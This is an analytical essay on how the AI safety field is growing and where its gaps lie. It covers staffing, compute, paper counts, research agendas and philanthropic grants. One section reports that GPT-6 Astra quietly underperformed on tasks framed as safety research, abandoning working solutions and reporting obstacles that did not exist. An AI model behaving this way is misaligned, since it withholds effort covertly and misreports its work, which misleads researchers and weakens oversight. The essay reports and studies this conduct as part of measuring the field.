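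AI is also improving at deciding what research to do, which coding statistics do not measure. Anthropic took moments from real research sessions when the human researcher was finding the work difficult, and compared Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude did at least as well 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and made the better choice 64 percent of the time by April 2026. Because the comparison used only these difficult moments, the result does not mean that Claude would choose better throughout a project.

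#### What this means for the headcount projections

These gains make headcount a poorer measure of research capacity, but they do not necessarily improve safety's position. If AI doubles the output of both safety and capabilities researchers, the ratio between their efforts stays the same. Whether the extra safety research is enough then depends on whether the need for it has grown. If the set of problems is fixed, the extra research is a large gain, unless the time left to solve them shrinks as fast as output grows.

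The gains may also reach the safety field later. Anthropic had not released the models behind its acceleration, so most safety researchers outside the company could not use them. Even with equal access, agents need computing power, and a small organisation can afford to run fewer of them. A safety researcher inside a leading company may therefore have much greater capacity than one outside, though both count equally in a headcount.

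Even if a 2022 projection of how many people will work on AI safety in 2028 proves correct, analysts can no longer use it alone to forecast how much research will get done. They would also need to know how much computing power the researchers have, which models they use and how well those models perform on safety research.

### When AI works less well on safety research

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on tasks presented as safety research, usually without telling the user. Researchers had noticed that it abandoned working solutions and reported nonexistent obstacles. One project evaluating whether models sabotage work was stuck for days until the team switched to another model.

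OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of coding tasks, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The code in each pair was technically identical, but the names, comments and documentation presented the work as either safety research or capabilities research. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16 percent under the capabilities framing. Sol showed essentially no difference.

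Open refusals explain little of the gap, which was still 5 percentage points after OpenAI excluded them. It was 4.7 points after OpenAI also excluded cases in which the model's written reasoning contained a decision to hold back, but fell to 0.75 points when OpenAI removed every case in which that reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research. It considered excessive caution the simplest explanation, since some safety work involves studying harmful behaviour, but had not established the cause. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50 percent larger.

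Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* collects reactions to the finding. Marcus Williams, who discussed OpenAI's results publicly, agreed that the model probably found the tasks suspicious and did not want to refuse openly. He added that hidden underperformance can slow safety research in particular, whatever the motive. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took the surprise as evidence that developers do not understand their models well enough to let AI build its successors.

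The effect on the field's capacity is probably modest so far. Astra completed about 38 percent fewer graded items under the safety framing. If AI did a quarter of a safety team's work and lost 38 percent of its output, the team would lose about 9 percent of its total output, or about five months of growth at 25 percent a year. If AI did all the work, the team would lose about two years of growth. These figures are illustrations, because a share of graded items does not translate directly into research output.

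The problem was rarer in everyday use, or at least harder to see. OpenAI found an explicit decision to withhold help without saying so in 0.25 percent of its employees' safety and alignment requests, compared with 0.11 percent of their capabilities requests. These figures may be too low, because most underperformance in the test involved no written decision.

The amount of work lost may matter less than the effect on research results. When an AI assistant quietly does a poor job, a researcher can conclude that a promising method does not work, or that a model lacks an ability it has. Researchers who know about the problem have to spend more time checking. In September, a MIRI employee who makes videos about existential risk reported that Claude usually got the work right the first time, while Astra could need hours of revisions and careful checking. This is one account from someone who disliked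 OpenAI, but it suggests that the choice of model can matter a lot.

The finding is also relevant to whether safety work grows with the number of models. A team that had tested GPT-5.6 Sol would have found nothing wrong, and the result would not have applied to its successor. Once someone has designed a test, running it on each new model takes little work. Explaining a failure takes much longer, and OpenAI had not found the cause more than two months after its researchers first noticed the problem.

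### Computing power for safety research

If AI does more of the research, the safety field's share of computing power becomes as important as its share of people. AI companies have published very little about this share. OpenAI promised 20 percent in 2023, but that was only a plan. Anthropic has now published a measurement for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, when about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety work.

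Safety's share was higher, about 12 percent, for AI-driven research and development. If the larger total includes that work, safety computing power was about twice as likely as capabilities computing power to go to AI-driven research. Safety teams at Anthropic may therefore have adopted AI agents more fully than their colleagues. The difference could also arise because capabilities teams use much of their computing power to train models, which involves little work by agents.

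Anthropic called both figures conservative and noted that compute is an imperfect measure of safety effort because some safety research depends more on human expertise. The figures also cover only one week, so they can't show a trend. If the 6 percent share stayed constant while the company's total compute grew 4x a year, safety compute would also grow 4x a year, much faster than the number of safety researchers.

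Even a small share of a leading company's compute costs a lot of money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 but has not said how much of that went to research and development. If the share was about half, as at OpenAI in 2025, 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute would cost about $300 million a quarter, or $1.2 billion a year, which is more than Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026. If the share was a quarter, the figure would be about $600 million a year.

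A comparison based only on philanthropy misses what may be the largest source of safety spending, AI companies themselves. But each company decides what counts as safety, and safety work that also makes its products more reliable is commercially useful. A company can also reassign the computing power it gives to safety research at any time. Outside researchers need their own computing power to check companies' claims or study questions that companies neglect.

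Safety organisations that want more compute face rising prices. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30 percent in 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic competed for supply. Anthropic had just agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one of xAI's data centres and part of another. At that price, the total Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026 would cover about 24 days of rent.

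## Which gaps growth fills and which it leaves

The AI safety field can grow by 25 percent a year and still have nobody doing some kinds of safety work. A headcount projection gives the size of the whole field but not how newcomers will divide among its research areas. The simplest assumption is that every area grows by the same percentage each year.

At 25 percent annual growth, an area with 5 people needs ln(10)/ln(1.25), or about 10.3 years, to reach 50, while an area with 100 people adds 25 in the first year. If every area grows at this rate, each keeps its share of the field, and an area with nobody in it stays empty.

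Something like this pattern seems likely because recruits need supervisors, who mostly train people in their own specialty. Funders can also more easily judge a group that already has results, and students tend to choose topics they have read about.

Proportional growth preserves imbalances between areas. If returns are logarithmic, a recruit to an area with 5 people contributes 20 times as much as a recruit to an equally important area with 100. After ten years, both areas are about nine times larger and each new recruit adds about a ninth as much, but a recruit to the smaller area still contributes 20 times as much as a recruit to the larger one.

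Someone from outside has to start work in an empty area. Let n(t) be the number of people in the area in year t and g the annual growth rate. If s people also enter from elsewhere each year, then

n(t + 1) = (1 + g) × n(t) + s

With 25 percent annual growth and one outsider joining each year, an area that starts empty has 33 people after ten years. If the outsiders start arriving three years later, it has only 15. An area that starts with 5 people and attracts no outsiders has 47. A small, steady supply of outsiders can thus bring an empty area close to the size of one with a head start, but a three-year delay leaves it less than half as large as it would have been.

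### Work that can wait and work that cannot

If the field will be several times larger in a few years, people working now should consider what their successors will be able to do. The philosopher Toby Ord examined this question in his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. His main reason for waiting, which he calls nearsightedness, is that the further away a threat is, the less people know about its form and about which work will help. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may learn that it addressed the wrong problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway.

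Other considerations favour an early start. Changing a field's direction is more valuable before it has gone far the wrong way. People benefit for longer from skills and better organisation if they acquire them sooner. Recruiting and fundraising can increase how much work others do later. Some research also has what Ord calls serial depth, meaning that each stage must finish before the next can begin, so adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this consideration, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of only a couple of years.

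Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He suggested that an early hour spent building the movement might produce a hundred hours of later work. At 25 percent annual growth, a hundredfold increase takes about 21 years, which fit his assumption that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. If transformative AI is five years away, the same hour produces only about three hours of later work. Ord recommended emphasising growth and direction for a decade, which has now passed, and direct research after that.

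Readers of the essay defended doing direct work early. One argued that a movement needs research to attract researchers, and that working on a problem can teach people things that planning cannot. Ord had already accepted that early research could help set a direction or give the field academic credibility.

Another reader said that an early worker in a growing field does a larger share of the total work. A third replied that someone who solves the easiest problems leaves harder ones for everyone else, so the two effects should cancel. The exception is when early work causes more work to follow.

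Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, built models of both cases. He compared safety work for a world in which human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work for a world in which it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. He assumed that the chance of solving the problem rises with the logarithm of all the work done before the deadline. An extra unit of work is then worth less when a larger total is coming. If today's work has no effect on how much others do, the calculation is

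value of work on early AI ÷ value of work on later AI = 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

The median guess among researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute was that AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive in the early period as in the later one. They judged present work 1.5 times as relevant to early AI as to later AI, because people could better foresee what would help. They also expected ten times as much total work on the problem if AI came later. By these guesses, work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on later AI, even though early AI was less likely.

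In Cotton-Barratt's other model, work grows in proportion to the work already done, much like the research areas above. Raising the total by 1 percent today leaves it 1 percent higher at every later date, so later workers do not dilute the contribution. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median guess was that later AI had received three times as much, so the ratio becomes 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, and work on later AI is about 50 percent more valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. The guesses also varied enough to reverse either result. For example, estimates of how much more total work later AI would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times.

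Many experts now expect AI sooner than those researchers did. If the two periods were equally likely and the other guesses stayed the same, the ratios would be 15 and 3, and work on early AI would rank higher in both models. The other guesses would change too, so these figures indicate the direction of the shift more reliably than its size. The field's growth also raises the relative value of work on early AI. At 25 percent annual growth, the field does about 3.5 times as much work in eight years as in four, so under logarithmic returns an extra person-year is worth about 3.5 times as much if AI arrives in four years rather than eight.

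*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* challenges the use of that result to justify a focus on early AI. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows would be good, and the essay argues that a good future is more likely on longer timelines because AI progress would probably be slower, giving institutions more time to respond. Cotton-Barratt's comparison leaves this out because it counts every averted catastrophe equally. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to know when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty should shape the whole portfolio of work.

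*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models a single funder who controls all the money and decides how much to spend each year on research and on influence, to maximise the chance that advanced AI goes well. A donor who controls only part of the money also has to predict how other donors will respond. Coefficient Giving is closer to the single funder than most donors are, since it supplies more than half of the philanthropic money.

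The field's expected growth lowers the value of research that a later recruit could do just as well, especially if AI agents may soon do it. It raises the value of founding an area, training its first supervisors, or starting research whose steps must be done in sequence over several years. But if AI may arrive before the new recruits can contribute, urgent direct work also becomes more valuable.

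### Where the people went

McAleese's 2025 recount assigns each technical organisation to one category, so it can be used to test the proportional model. The table below shows the main categories and two smaller ones but omits a large miscellaneous category for research that is hard to classify.

| Category | FTEs in 2025 | Of these, at organisations founded since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | 65 |
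| Evaluations | 100 | 100 |
| Language model safety | 82 | 20 |
| Reinforcement learning safety | 29 | 0 |
| AI security | 21 | 18 |
| AI control | 11 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1 |

All 100 FTEs in evaluations, meaning tests of what AI models can do and how they behave, were at three organisations that date from 2023: the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research. An analyst who had extended each category from 2022 would have predicted no evaluation organisations in 2025 and missed a sixth of the technical field. The projection of the field's total size still held up reasonably well.

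The area grew partly out of existing work. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which McAleese classed under theoretical research. But half of the evaluation staff in 2025 worked for an institute created by the British government. Creating it was an outside decision of the kind that the term s represents, and no growth rate from 2022 would have captured it.

Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for something to be an agent and pursue goals, shrank. The largest group in the table, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024, and the area is so small that this outweighed several years of growth. The agent foundations groups that existed in 2022 had 17 FTEs between them, assuming each had already reached the size in the table. At 25 percent a year they would have had 33 by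 2025, but the category had 8. MIRI's 10 researchers are no longer on the technical list, and the non-technical list includes 5 people from MIRI under advocacy.

Seven other categories have only one organisation each, with 20 FTEs in total. They include research on chain-of-thought monitoring (reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble), on provably safe AI, and on the risk that AI locks in bad values or institutions. An area with one person would take about a decade to reach ten if it grew by 25 percent a year.

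These categories are approximate. McAleese counted all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers under interpretability, though the company also does other safety research, and all 30 of Google DeepMind's under miscellaneous. The count for a small category may therefore leave out people working on it inside large organisations. This is probably true of AI control, which includes methods for safely getting useful work out of a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers. Several AI companies study AI control, but the table lists only Redwood Research and one person at another group under it.

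### Where the papers went

Conference papers are distributed differently. The July 2026 study of three machine-learning conferences sorted 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026 into 17 topics.

| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
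| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1% |
| AI control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% |
| AI welfare | 2 | 0.1% |

The five largest topics account for more than four-fifths of the papers. Most of these topics concern current models and suit the standard machine-learning paper, in which researchers propose a method and measure it against others. Red-teaming, for example, means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and a successful attack is easy to report. By contrast, only five papers are mainly about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, so that they can study it.

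Adversarial robustness, or making models withstand inputs designed to fool them, was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring, and research on scheming and deception all grew from almost nothing, so a topic with no papers in one year may still grow later.

The conference figures understate the size of several small topics. Evaluators publish much of their work as reports on their own websites, which helps explain why evaluations have about a sixth of the technical staff but only 2 percent of the papers. Control researchers also rely on preprints and forum posts. The 2025 edition of Arb Research's annual review lists 22 publications on control from about a year, more than twice as many as the three conferences accepted in eight years. Even if control had ten times as many conference papers, it would have only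 a seventh as many as interpretability, so it is probably the smaller topic, though the conference figures may exaggerate the difference.

Classification also lowers some of the counts. Each paper gets only one topic, so a paper that builds a model organism to test an interpretability method may count only toward interpretability. The two papers on AI welfare (whether AI systems can be harmed or benefited) are poor evidence of how many people work on it. The topic partly falls outside the study's definition of safety, and philosophers who write about it have little reason to submit to a machine-learning conference.

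### Research agendas over three years

The annual reviews break the field down further, listing as many technical research agendas as the reviewers can find and estimating how many FTEs work on each. The series began with the *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, which covers 2023, and continued with the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* and the 2025 edition.

| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
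|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | about 63 | over 100 | over 100 |
| Reverse-engineering models | about 80 | over 100 | 100–200 |
| Formal guarantees of safety | about 6 | 10–50 | 10–100 |
| AI control | about 10 | 9 | 5–50 |
| Theory of power-seeking and corrigibility | 3 | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | about 2 | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Brain-like AI safety | 1 | 1 | 1–5 |

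The last four rows stayed small. Corrigibility researchers study how to make an AI system accept correction and shutdown. Work on natural abstractions tests whether different kinds of mind learn similar concepts, which would make an AI's internal concepts easier to understand. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims at a mathematical theory of agents and of what it means for one agent to share another's goals. Steve Byrnes studies the brain circuits behind human social instincts, hoping to build something similar into AI.

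The learning-theoretic agenda fits the proportional model well. It grew from 2 people to 3 in two years, or 22 percent a year, about the same rate as the whole field. At that rate it would need about six more years to reach 10 people. Agendas like this one demand a lot of mathematics or neuroscience and have few people who could supervise a newcomer, so a larger supply of machine-learning graduates does little to help them grow.

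The *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* suggested, with low confidence, that reverse-engineering models, by contrast, probably already had enough people working on it. The review also called this form of interpretability an excellent way into the field, with plenty of ready-made projects for beginners, and the area kept growing. Convenience seems to have influenced where newcomers went at least as much as any judgement about where the field was short of people.

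Work on formal guarantees, which aims for AI systems whose outputs provably meet a safety specification, grew for another reason. The 2023 review listed two small efforts, one with very roughly £50 million behind it, much of it from the British government. By 2024 several teams were working on a combined agenda. A committed funder can evidently move an area out of the smallest group within a year or two, though the later ranges are too wide to show by how much.

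Some gaps filled without a new funder or organisation. One was emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general. The topic had no entry the year before, but the 2025 edition lists 17 publications and 10 to 50 people, many of whom came from existing groups. The proportional model leaves out such moves, though they are the quickest way to fill a gap. A field of 600 researchers can put ten of them on a new problem within months if the result is striking and they already have the skills. It can do much less about a problem that requires years of different training.

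The three editions are difficult to compare. According to the 2025 edition's *Methodology* page, the reviewers reorganised the agendas, searched more widely, and ended with about 800 links, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The page puts the field's growth at around 20 percent a year, which would have raised 300 links only to 360, so most of the increase came from changes in how the reviewers searched and sorted. Many estimates are also just ranges, and the 2025 range for control runs from half to five times its 2023 size. The reviewers describe their reviews as shallow, and the 2024 reviewers spent only about an hour on each entry.

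An agenda may also be small because most researchers have looked at it and expect little from it. Headcounts and paper counts cannot distinguish this from neglect.

### Policy advocacy and projects with no staff

The reviews leave out policy, the main subject of a landscape report Michael Dickens wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Dickens argued that too few people in AI safety try to get policies adopted, compared with the number who study which policies would be good. He listed seven organisations that talk to policymakers about existential risk from AI, and noted that some had at most one full-time person doing this. He found only three that draft legislation on it, one of which had mostly shut down. His two leading recommendations on AI risk were to talk to policymakers more and to draft more legislation.

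In the report's executive summary, Rethink Priorities claims that funding for putting safety ideas into practice is less than 10 percent of funding for research. This figure deserves little weight because Dickens wrote that he had not seriously tried to estimate how funding was divided. The AI research tool he used counted about twice as many technical researchers as policy people, but it miscounted some of them. He also cited an estimate from LinkedIn data that governance researchers outnumber governance advocates by three to one.

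McAleese's figures show a weaker version of the same pattern. His non-technical list has 161 FTEs at organisations he classed as research, about twice the 79 at those he classed as advocacy. Another 223 are under governance, which includes government offices that write and enforce rules. More than half of the advocacy staff worked at groups or teams formed in 2023 or later, so advocacy was still small in 2025 but had grown quickly.

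A reader who sits on an international working group on AI supported Dickens with an example. Large companies employ people solely to attend the meetings that set technical standards, while the few safety experts who attend must also do research, teach and raise funds. The reader, who had also served on funding panels, thought grantmakers find this kind of work hard to assess and philanthropists struggle to get excited about it. If so, the gap will persist even when funding is plentiful.

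The main objection to more advocacy is that it could do harm. Dickens acknowledged that warnings about powerful AI had encouraged some people to build it first, and that people he respected expected advocacy to backfire by default. He replied that peaceful protests tend to increase public support, and inferred that milder forms of advocacy are unlikely to reduce it. This evidence is indirect, because legislators may not respond to lobbying the way the public responds to protests. Some critics also doubt that strong regulation is politically feasible. Dickens answered that a major California safety bill had passed the legislature and failed only because of a veto. Others worry that strong regulation would slow careful developers more than reckless ones. Dickens thought international agreements could avoid this problem but gave no argument for that view.

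Rethink Priorities had asked Dickens for a broad review, but he examined only two areas in depth, advocacy on AI risk and the effects of AI on animals. He had three months and no background in policy. He set technical research aside because it seemed better funded and other people were already looking for gaps in it. His findings are therefore evidence that advocacy is short of people, but not that its shortage is worse than in every technical area.

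A simple calculation based on neglectedness supports work on animal welfare. Dickens supposed an 80 percent chance that AI aligned with human values would also be good for animals, leaving a 20 percent chance of a bad outcome. This work receives less than 5 percent of AI safety resources, according to the executive summary. If the value of extra money falls in proportion to the resources already invested, it does more good there than in AI safety generally. But the calculation assumes that the two problems are equally important and equally easy to make progress on, and Dickens thought animal welfare was probably less important.

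Dickens also found projects that, to his knowledge, nobody was working on. One was a rigorous analysis of how "alignment bootstrapping", the plan to have AI solve the alignment problem, could fail. Another was research on steering AI development so that it reduces other existential risks, such as nuclear war. Despite this neglect, he recommended neither as a priority. He doubted that further criticism of alignment bootstrapping would change AI companies' plans, and he thought that the research on other existential risks looked hard and mattered less if AI development slowed down.

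Dickens passed over the welfare of digital minds for a different reason, although he considered it extremely important and more neglected than misalignment. He reasoned that people gain little by working on the problem now if advanced AI can help solve it, and have little hope of finishing in time if it can't. He recognised that this leaves out the case where the problem takes several years to solve and those years are available. He thought that case unlikely but had not studied it closely. Starting early would matter most in that case, because a larger field later could not make up the lost time.

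### Whether the 2026 money reaches the gaps

Coefficient Giving has named four of its large recent AI grants. They total at least $308 million, a little under a third of the $1 billion it expects to commit in 2026.

| Recipient | Amount | New or existing | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | New | Rigorous alignment research |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million for two years | Existing | Expanding its technical research |
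| Epoch AI | $68 million for three years | Existing | Data, benchmarks and economics of AI |
| Institute led by Jacob Tsimerman | $10 million initially | New | Drawing mathematicians into AI safety |

New organisations receive about 55 percent of this money, but they do not necessarily open new areas, and an established organisation may be the only group in a small area.

Resolution will probably expand work on asymptotic guarantees, a small area in which researchers try to prove that a safety method would work given enough data, training and computing power. The 2025 review listed Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, under this agenda and put the number of people working on it at 5 to 10. At $500,000 per person per year, Resolution's $160 million grant would pay for 320 person-years of work, though Resolution may also do other kinds of research and could spend much of the money on computing.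 Even so, this one grant could do more for theoretical alignment research than many years of proportional growth.

The Redwood grant goes to an established group, but Redwood had 10 of the 11 FTEs that McAleese classed under control. Growth at 25 percent a year would bring Redwood to about 16 people after two years. If each person cost $1 million a year, including computing, $35 million a year would support 35 people. Enlarging an existing group can fill a gap when that group employs nearly everyone in the area. It also leaves the area dependent on one organisation's judgement, as agent foundations was when MIRI changed course.

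Epoch AI is the clearest case of growth in established work. It is roughly tripling its capacity, and its new grant is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four years. The new grant comes to about $23 million a year, up from less than $9 million. Part of the money will pay for new programmes on the economics of AI, but most of the expansion is in benchmarks and data, which Epoch already produces.

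The mathematics institute is meant to bring new people into AI safety more than to advance a particular topic. Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, and the institute will encourage other leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, where they could supply the skills that theoretical agendas lack. Coefficient Giving approved the grant 12 days after its first conversation about it, so a lack of money need not delay a founder it already wants to support.

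In September 2026 the funder also launched Project Tailwind to find and fund people who might start ambitious AI safety organisations. It thinks many staff at leading AI companies could achieve more by starting their own projects. The project is meant to supply the outsiders that an empty area needs. Its effect on the field's size will depend on how many founders come from capabilities work, since those who leave a company's safety team only move from one area of the field to another. Whether it fills gaps will depend on what the founders choose to work on, and ambitious researchers may well prefer the areas they already know.

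Coefficient Giving's limited staff time could also favour large existing groups. It says that staff time is the main thing preventing it from increasing its impact, and that it turns down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. One $70 million grant to a familiar team probably takes much less staff time than 70 grants of $1 million to unfamiliar ones, but research agendas with two or three people can use only small grants. Smaller funders are better placed to support these agendas, provided they have people who can judge the research.

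Published totals don't show how the rest of the money is divided. The $1 billion covers technical safety, security and field-building, with no breakdown by research agenda. There is also little information about funding for the advocacy Dickens wanted, although the funder recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Research on digital minds may benefit least. Good Ventures, its main backer, had withdrawn from the subject by 2024, so the field's largest source of growth may leave that area to other donors.
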